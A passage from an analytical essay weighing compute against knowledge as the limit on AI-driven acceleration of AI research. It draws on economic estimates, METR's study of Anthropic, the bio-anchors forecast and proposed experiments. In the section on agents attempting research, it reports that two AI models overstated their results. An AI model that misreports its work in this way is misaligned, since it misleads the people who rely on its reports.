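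But testing whether an idea works in the largest models may require an experiment close to their size. Whitfill and Wu also ran the analysis with compute measured as the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, no amount of extra thought can make up for a missing experiment.

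If that is right, discoveries could sustain an explosion only if they made further discoveries easier to find. In that case human researchers could start one without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Better algorithms wouldn't allow more near-frontier experiments either. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they improve the frontier model by the same proportion, so experiments have to be scaled up to stay near the frontier.

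Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The largest problem is that companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's later figures for OpenAI that year suggest that research used several times as much compute as the final training runs.

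A fixed ratio especially weakens the estimate based on experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the data can't show how companies would respond if it did. The estimate of −0.10 therefore deserves little weight, but the worry behind it is still reasonable, and the estimate of 2.58 doesn't refute it.

### What a return of 1.07 means

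Tadepalli, whose model leaves out experiment and training compute, asks whether automated researchers could replace human ones fast enough to cause an explosion.

AI research can speed itself up on a fixed stock of chips only if both capability and efficiency improve quickly. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while gains in capability alone spread the same automated workforce over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates a return for each, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates.

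The capability return is 3.45, well above 1. This estimate relies on METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Given how working hours are spread over tasks of different lengths, each doubling would automate about 60% of the research work that still needs people. But the evidence on long tasks is thin. The estimate uses 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, while research projects last for months.

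The efficiency return is much closer to the line. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed task has fallen, giving half the weight to the cost of running models on a test of graduate-level science. The average is a 2.5-fold improvement each year. Staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The return is the ratio of the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale:

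0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Doubling the total research ever done therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, while a factor of 2 would keep the pace steady. By the formula for doubling times, each doubling of efficiency would take about 4% less time than the last. Doublings would come twice as often only after efficiency had improved about 40,000-fold. This acceleration counts as an explosion by the usual definition, but for a long time it would look much like steady exponential growth.

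Because the inputs are so uncertain, Tadepalli drew values for them at random 200,000 times. The efficiency return was above 1 in 56% of the draws, the capability return in 85%, and both in 49%. The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and on a model that leaves out two uses of compute, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

The efficiency return is 1.07 when only people count as research inputs. Including the compute spent on experiments could change the result, because research inputs would then have grown at a rate of about 1.15 instead of 0.86, and the return would drop to 0.8.

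Training compute raises a similar problem because some of the best algorithmic improvements help most in large training runs. In Forethought's article on data bottlenecks, Davidson suggests that algorithms might have improved only half as fast if training compute had stayed constant, which would halve the return. The table shows how halving the return changes two estimates if the first doubling takes one month.

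| Return to research | 2nd doubling (months) | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.89 (Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Half of that, 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Half of that, 0.54 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.1 |

Halving the return turns acceleration into slowdown in both cases, as it would for any return below 2. Even the slowest row shows four doublings, a 16-fold gain, in about a year.

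Applying Davidson's suggestion to the 1.07 is only a rough exercise, because that figure mostly reflects the cost of running models, whereas he is concerned with training them. One of the four estimates behind it also already excludes scale-dependent improvements. Without that estimate, the return would be about 1.26. Half of that is 0.63, so the conclusion doesn't change, though the one-half is Davidson's guess.

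Improvements that work only at large scale are also easy to miss in small trials. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises this as a problem for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. On a fixed stock of chips, a million automated researchers would have to share the chips that a few thousand people use now.

### Why the estimates differ

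Naam is much more pessimistic than the economists. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That is a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is enough, compared with about 0.6 for Cunningham and colleagues and 1.07 for Tadepalli.

Much of the gap arises because the two estimates describe different times. Cunningham and colleagues use a return to research of 1, close to Tadepalli's 1.07, but they differ from him on how much research effort rises when efficiency doubles. They put the rise at about half under present conditions, because people still do much of the work and AI only makes them faster. In Tadepalli's model, AI eventually does almost all of the research, so doubling efficiency doubles the workforce and nearly doubles the research. Both estimates could therefore be right, with the loop at 0.6 today and passing 1 later.

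Naam is also less impressed by present systems, citing OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. OpenAI's models completed without human help only 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Success fell to 80% for tasks of roughly 15 minutes, while in METR's coding tests Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on three-hour tasks. Some gap is expected because the two sets of tasks differ, but these task lengths differ by a factor of twelve.

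The result depends heavily on how much AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues mention a METR survey from early 2026 in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Using those figures in the acceleration condition instead of Anthropic's fourfold gain gives a loop strength of 0.14 to 0.28, close to Naam's range. The survey therefore supports Naam's view of the present, while the estimate from Anthropic's staff implies that the loop is over halfway to meeting the condition.

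Estimates of the return to research also differ, partly because they come from different kinds of software. Forethought collected central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Estimates are also lower when research effort includes experiment compute than when it includes only people. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI conclude that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and the many published values on either side of 1 support that view.

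### Agents that try to do the research

All of these calculations assume that AI systems can find new research ideas about as well as the people they replace. Epoch AI tested this assumption more directly in October 2026 by giving agents a machine-learning problem for which people had recently found a better method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In that method, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper on this method and had to find an equally good one of their own, with thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments.

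OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models whose training data already covered the human method did better but still did not fully solve the problem.

This is roughly what we would expect from Davidson's paradigm tax. AI systems seem to be much better at using a method that people have written about than at inventing one. If so, the returns to research measured on human researchers may not carry over to automated ones, because automated researchers would run out of human methods to apply during an explosion. Even knowing the answer was not enough for the models, which suggests that they had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

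However, the comparison is weaker than it looks. The newer models may have done better because they were more capable, regardless of what they had read. The test also used a single method that had worked well enough to publish, and most human researchers with the same problem and a similar budget probably would not have matched it. A loop with a million agents would need only a few to succeed, if the others could tell which ones had succeeded. The overstated reports make those successes harder to identify, because agents that share a log would receive false claims along with true ones.

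Other tests point to a similar weakness. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering for an unpublished research question, and the researchers who had worked on the question rejected both results. METR also had agents speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 in labour for each 1% gained. The agents' results come from a single run, but running out of easy ideas this early would stop AI research from continuing to speed itself up.

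### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR studied internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how fast the whole company was progressing, which individual tests can't show. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

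The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. On those figures, scores would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

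METR's assessment is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research noticeably, and it makes Naam's view of the loop harder to hold. But it does not show what would happen on a fixed stock of chips. It rules out faster growth in training compute, but not continued growth. The compute that runs AI assistants may also have grown very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If a company speeds up its research by using far more inference compute, that does not show that discoveries alone would be enough to speed it up.

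Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, a doubling of research effort would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and a researcher who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

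A twelvefold gain for researchers and a twofold gain for the company could both be true. By one estimate, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute and researchers have an elasticity of substitution of 1, and only the researchers become 12 times as productive, compute would limit the rise in total research effort to a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3.

The index could exaggerate the speed-up because it covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on models that Anthropic had not released. An earlier estimate of the speed-up, made without the newest of them, was 1.7 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with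 Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. He had always doubted this, and thinks the internal models rule it out.

People still direct the work. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a reply carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of the conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He also cites METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

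METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence of a serious one in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks. The finding is still the closest anyone outside Anthropic has come to a direct answer on whether knowledge or compute is the limit, but it applies to a company that keeps buying chips. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, including the analysis of bottlenecks. McCandlish says that publishing this evidence would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster. Anthropic's own publications are not a good substitute, since METR found that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI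 development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

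## Why the transition is hard to forecast and how it could be tested

METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff and still had little confidence in its answer about bottlenecks. Outsiders have far less information. Better access would help, but much of the difficulty is that there is no past example of AI research continuing without people or without new chips.

### Inputs that grow together

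Compute, data and staff have all grown quickly at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that each year the computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold, staff at the leading companies two- to threefold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold.

Suppose that chip capacity has grown exactly 3.3-fold and staff exactly 2.5-fold every year. If efficiency is proportional to chip capacity to the power of 0.92, it triples every year. It also triples every year if it is instead proportional to the number of staff to the power of 1.2. Both theories fit the past perfectly. But if companies kept expanding their staff at the same rate and stopped adding chips, efficiency would stop rising under the first theory and keep tripling under the second.

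Comparing companies within a single year doesn't solve the problem. If the companies with the best methods also buy the most chips, researchers will attribute to compute some of the gains that came from methods. They need cases in which only one input changed.

### Thresholds and scale

A trend can also end abruptly when one obstacle is removed. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher at a leading company who thinks a key step is for models to judge their own answers. Human time would then no longer limit progress.

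Suppose a project takes 40 hours of human work, including four hours of checking results, and AI takes over the other 36. However fast the AI gets, the project can't go more than ten times as fast as before. Once a model can do the checking too, that cap disappears, and compute or data becomes the limit. Forecasters could not tell which from earlier records, because human checking always limited the project before compute or data could. Continual learning is hard to forecast for a similar reason, since no existing trend shows what happens when deployed agents keep most of what they learn.

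Small experiments can also mislead by ranking two methods in the wrong order. Suppose the removable part of a model's loss is C^−0.05 with an old method and 1.2 × C^−0.06 with a new one, where C is compute as a multiple of that used in the smallest trial. The new method's removable loss is 20% higher in the smallest trial and still 12% higher in one with a thousand times the compute. The new method becomes better only above about 80 million times the compute of the smallest trial.

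Gaps that large exist between research experiments and commercial models, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. A company that judged methods by small trials could therefore discard its best one. Results from teams of five or ten agents may predict just as poorly what 10,000 would do.

### What companies could publish

The most useful measurements, if anyone has made them, are inside AI companies. James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss the case for making such data public in Forethought's podcast on bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues have listed the data they would ask for, and the table gives the main items.

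| Quantity | What outsiders have | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year | Training compute of models since 2024, and efficiency at several scales |
| Research staff | Total headcount | Numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers |
| Experiment compute | Its share of compute spending at a few companies | Spending by research area over time |
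| Inference compute used for research | Almost nothing | Spending by research area over time |
| Data | Very few estimates | Total spending on data |
| AI's contribution to research | Surveys of staff | The share of technical advances that AI produced |

Most of these items are amounts, and measuring them more accurately would not separate the effects of inputs that rise together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also suggest an experiment in which a company randomly varies how much staff and compute each team gets. This would show directly whether more researchers can make up for running fewer experiments, but it would be expensive. AI agents could stand in for the extra staff at lower cost. The cheapest option is to ask managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

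That survey would probably be too imprecise, because managers can't distinguish between the effects it would ask about. In the standard formula with equal weights, doubling one input raises output by 33% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2. Asking about ten times as many researchers would work better, because output would then be 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 times as high, although few managers have experience on which to base an answer.

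Companies also have reasons not to share evidence, so it may become harder to obtain as the question becomes more urgent. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence because competitors could use it. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected a public release.

### A forecast built on compute

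The best-known attempt to forecast AI from compute went wrong because of one of these poorly measured numbers. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the framework treats compute as a key bottleneck, which turns a question about intelligence into one about measurable quantities.

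Nobody knew how much compute such a training run would take, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology and gave each a weight. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another added up the computation in the brains of all animals over the course of evolution. She then used trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency to project when enough compute would be available. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

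Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges that date to be about twenty years too late. Cotra was roughly right about spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by 30% a year, and later estimates put the improvement at 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold.

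Alexander says that the model had about twelve powers of ten to cross. The table shows how long that takes if growth stays constant.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow by 12 powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, as Cotra assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| 1.7-fold, the rate in her main source | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| 3-fold, with her growth in compute | 8.3-fold | 13 |
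| 3-fold, with actual growth in compute | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Her own date was more than 22 years after 2020 because she assumed growth in spending would eventually slow. Correcting efficiency alone removes nine of the ten years between the top and bottom rows.

Cotra wrote at the time that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate in her forecast, reasoning that a narrow task with a clear score would improve faster than general ability. But progress on this task was slow, because it was easy and researchers had already found most of the gains. The same source reported halving times of 25 days to six months on other, mostly harder tasks.

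Other forecasters did no better. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran Cotra's model with inputs from a forecasting tournament. With the inputs from superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions), the model gave only a 35% chance of enough compute by 2070. In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's help with AI research to the model, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Croxton put measured growth rates into Davidson's version, it gave 2030.

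Alexander concludes that the approach was sound and one number was wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that a method cannot produce good numbers about something its user doesn't understand. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, their errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. The errors cancel this way only if every guess is roughly sound, and averaging in a figure for nematodes doesn't improve the estimate. Alexander points out that the strangest anchors cancelled out, so removing them barely changes the result.

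Errors in growth rates are a worse problem than either of them suggests, because such errors compound. Cotra's efficiency rate was wrong by a factor of 2.3 a year, which becomes a factor of more than 4,000 in ten years. Over a longer forecast, this matters more than any plausible error in the size of a brain.

Alexander also takes the record as support for forecasting from compute, because progress since 2020 has followed effective compute. But effective compute includes algorithmic efficiency, and measured efficiency includes gains from better data. On his figures, a little under half of the growth in effective compute came from something other than more computation. The forecast went wrong on measured algorithmic efficiency, which mixes the effects of algorithms, data and scale. In a software intelligence explosion, all the progress would have to come from gains in that measure.

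### Scoring the 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky made their predictions in words, and these were even harder to score. In 2023 a member of the forum LessWrong went through the collected debate and asked, for each prediction, whose followers would have been more surprised by later events.

By that standard, Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. He was also right that AI would probably arrive before computer copies of human brains. Hanson had thought the copies were slightly more likely to come first. Hanson was right that AI systems would converge on similar designs and that knowledge and improvements would pass easily between them. He was also right that hardware would matter a great deal, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as clever as a person's. Overall, the reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better.

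Readers disagreed about most of this. Hanson's praise for Cyc counts against him if he meant that people should enter facts by hand, but much less if he meant only that a mind needs a lot of content. One reader took the praise to imply that deep learning could never have worked. If that reading is right, Hanson lost far more than one point.

The evidence for sharing is equally open to dispute. Nearly every developer now uses the transformer, so improvements to it spread easily. But these improvements are shared designs, and the original dispute was about sharing what AI systems had learned. One commenter thought Yudkowsky was right on this point, because developers usually train each large model from scratch and reuse almost nothing from the last one. That would be very surprising if Hanson were right.

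Another reader doubted that the history of deep learning favoured hardware. The reader thought that researchers in 2008 would have got further with the papers that explain how to build a transformer than with today's chips. The chips and the ideas arrived together, so the historical record can't show which mattered more. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, did not resolve the disagreement either. Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his view, and Hanson answered that his own view had always allowed narrow tools to work without much content.

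The debate lasted for hundreds of pages, but neither man named a measurement that would decide it.

### What researchers said in 2025

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit on automating AI research in 11 interviews, and data in five. These are counts of topics raised in conversation. Some of the researchers who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that money could solve, and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. One researcher at a leading company could see no limit except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you."

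The count probably understates how many of them expected a shortage of knowledge. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. People learn this kind of research judgement from experience, and little of it is written down.

The sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers see unpublished results, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies.

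When asked what would change their minds, the researchers most often named better programming by AI, including working alone for longer. One wondered when models would manage 40-hour tasks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at a 40-hour time horizon. Progress on long tasks is good evidence that AI is getting better at research, but both sides expected it, so it can't show whether knowledge or compute is the limit.

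Numerical forecasts from the same period may also have been too cautious. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025 experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026, which implies an even larger speed-up under the usual scaling law. But some of this may be OpenAI catching up, so it is too early to say that the forecasters were wrong.

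### Old designs and new text

The most direct way to test whether data or design matters more is to train old kinds of model on new text, and new kinds on old text, with equal compute. Patel and Han did this at small scale and found that text mattered more. If knowledge has driven progress, an old design with new text should stay close to a modern one as training runs get larger. If the best designs need scale, the modern design's lead should grow with compute.

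However, new text can indirectly add the benefit of more compute, because larger models wrote some of it. It may also contain test questions. Researchers could separate these effects by using modern filters to select only from pages written before chatbots existed, so that any gain would come from better selection. A similar comparison of old and new practice problems in the later stages of training would be at least as useful, because reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent progress.

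In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) compared two models that had the same design and the same compute but learned from different text. The first, talkie, has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Its "modern twin" learned from modern text. The twin did better on standard tests, but about half of its lead disappeared when they removed questions about things that did not exist in 1930.

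So around half of the apparent difference in ability came from differences in which facts the two models' training data contained. Poor scans of old books explain some of the rest, since a model learns less from garbled words. A general test can therefore be misleading as a measure of the value of data.

### Models that know nothing after a given date

In a more ambitious test, researchers could ask a date-limited model for a discovery that people made after its cutoff. If compute can replace new knowledge, a model with enough compute should be able to reason from the old text to the discovery. If knowledge has to come from the world, more compute should help little until researchers also supply the results of the experiments that followed. Those who expect better learning algorithms would predict that a more sample-efficient model gets further with the same text.

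A good version of the test would therefore vary compute and experimental results separately. Researchers might train models of several sizes on only the physics of 1895, and models of the same sizes on that text plus the puzzling later measurements of radiation from hot objects. If larger models did much better even without the measurements, that would be strong evidence against Luuk's view that discoveries have to wait for experiments.

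It is also possible that neither input would be enough. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that some discoveries require giving up a rule that all the existing theory depends on. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that objects exchange energy only in fixed amounts, which nothing in classical mechanics allowed for. A model that has learned to continue the old physics may patch it instead. If large models given the measurements Planck had still failed to reach his proposal, that would support the argument.

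People have begun to build such models. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes how the researcher Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 and asked it to work out quantum mechanics. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports plans for a larger version of talkie and raises the question of whether it could anticipate later discoveries.

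These models are so small that a failure would be weak evidence. By the usual rule of six calculations per weight per token, talkie's training took about 2 × 10^22 calculations, a thousandth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used. Training Hla's model took about a 45,000th of GPT-4's total. A modern model of that size would struggle with quantum mechanics even with the textbooks in its training data. There may also be too little surviving text from before 1900 to train a much larger model well, and a failure caused by that shortage would look like a failure of reasoning.

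A success could be misleading too, because later knowledge leaks into the models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, points to stray modern text in the archives and to the modern models that helped turn talkie into a chatbot. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several historical models with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Events after a model's cutoff were generally more surprising to it, as expected, but this measure is not enough to rule out leaks. Even a correct answer about an earlier event might come from a modern account of it.

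A model's knowledge also fades gradually around its cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose texts stop in 1840. Its developers measured how well it predicted accounts of each year's events in histories that scholars compiled later. The predictions got gradually worse, starting before 1840, because the court chronicles that dominate the training text for that period end in 1820. Most writing about an event is done some time after it happens, so a model with a cutoff of 1900 may know the physics of the 1890s much less well than a physicist of the time did.

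Later knowledge is hardest to keep out of the question itself. Anyone who asks a model about radiation from hot objects already knows that this puzzle, out of hundreds in 1900, was the one that mattered. A fairer test would give the model a long list of open problems from that time and let it choose which ones to work on.

### Pooled and isolated agents

Existing experiments with shared notes last hours, and the agents' weights don't change. A test of shared learning would need many rounds and lasting changes to the weights. Suppose a company takes 200 copies of a model and gives each a different stream of work. After each round, half of the copies train only on their own experience, and the other half train on the experience of everyone in their group. Both groups get the same total compute for working and training. After every round, all the copies take on jobs that none of them has seen.

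If shared learning can drive an explosion, the pooled group's lead should grow by more each round. If compute is the limit, the lead should appear early and then level off, because the pooled agents still have no more time to think than the others. If useful knowledge is slow to gather, both groups should improve slowly on real work, even if they improve quickly on simulated tasks.

The researchers would have to compare each group's average performance, because the best of a hundred agents would look good in either group. Agents might also improve just from training on more material, whatever its content. A third group, trained on an equal amount of experience from unrelated jobs, would show how much of the benefit came from the lessons. The new jobs would have to differ from the old ones by varying amounts, since agents that had memorised other agents' answers would do well only on close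 copies.

### When compute growth slows

A period with few new chips would come closest to the conditions of a software explosion. Epoch AI's capability index rises by about 4.5 points when effective compute doubles, so growth of 10.7-fold a year adds about 15 points. If compute stopped growing and efficiency kept tripling every year, the index would still gain about 7 points a year. If half of the growth in efficiency depends on growing compute, the gain would be under 4 points, and if all of it does, progress would nearly stop. If discoveries alone can sustain an acceleration, yearly gains would drop at first and then rise again without new chips.

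Growth in training compute has already partly slowed. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* cites estimates that training GPT-5 took only about 2.5 times as much compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the last. But reasoning and reinforcement learning used a lot of compute in those years, so the slowdown is weak evidence of a general compute shortage.

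The cause of a slowdown in the growth of computing power matters as much as its size. If investors stop paying for chips because progress has disappointed them, slow progress has caused the shortage, but it will look as if the shortage slowed progress. Local opposition to data centres provides better evidence, because it has little to do with how well the research is going. Cunningham and colleagues note that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But a company that loses one site can often build at another, so its total compute may hardly change.

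Comparing countries or companies has a different weakness, because developers with few chips can distil the models of developers with many. Only a slowdown in the growth of computing power at the frontier would avoid this problem. Even then, developers could gradually shift to methods that need less computing power, so the first year of a shortage could look much worse than the fifth.

### What each extra copy adds

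Dwarkesh Patel expects learning from deployment to follow a power law. A company could measure the exponent without deploying more agents. It would save the records from all its deployed copies, then train three versions of the next model with equal compute, using all the records for one, a random tenth for another and a random hundredth for the third. It would then test each version on new jobs.

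| Exponent | Share of the full gain from a tenth of the copies | From a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 63% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 4% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If the exponent is near zero, a few copies would learn almost everything and the rest would only relearn the same things. An exponent near 1 would make the number of deployed copies one of a company's most valuable assets. If compute is the limit, the versions should score about the same at first, and their scores should diverge only when the company trains them for longer.

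Choosing the copies at random matters because a simple comparison over time would mix the effect of more deployments with other changes. A company with more deployments also earns more, buys more chips and hires more people. Its customers may change too, if the first 1,000 copies go to programmers and the next 100,000 to hospitals, where the problems are less familiar to the model. The exponent could therefore fall within each type of work while the model still gained a lot from being used in new types.

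### Signs to watch for

If agents share what they learn, an agent should get better at a job between model releases because other copies have been doing that job elsewhere. Agents at companies that contributed no data should improve too. The improvement should also depend on where the agents have worked. If a developer deployed its agents in insurance but not in shipping, they should improve faster at insurance, even if the two were equally hard to begin with.

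Competition would also change if experience became decisive. The company with the most agents at work would pull ahead of rivals with as many chips. Ten of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that companies short of compute might keep their best models for internal research. A company that valued experience more would instead deploy those models to customers, even at a loss, and pay for the right to learn from the work.

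This would amount to an intelligence explosion only if the learning itself sped up. Researchers could test for that by measuring how much practice an agent needs to become good at an unfamiliar job. If that amount fell with each generation, and the generations came closer together while training compute stayed the same, shared learning would be speeding up further learning.

The strongest evidence against this view would be agents that keep what they learn but improve no faster than before. For example, a developer might solve continual learning and deploy a hundred times as many copies, yet see its models improve at the same rate. It would also count against this view if rivals with few customers kept catching up within months, or if the largest gains stayed in mathematics and programming, where a system can make and check its own practice problems. If progress slowed soon after chips became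 scarce, while millions of agents kept pooling their experience, compute would be the limiting factor.
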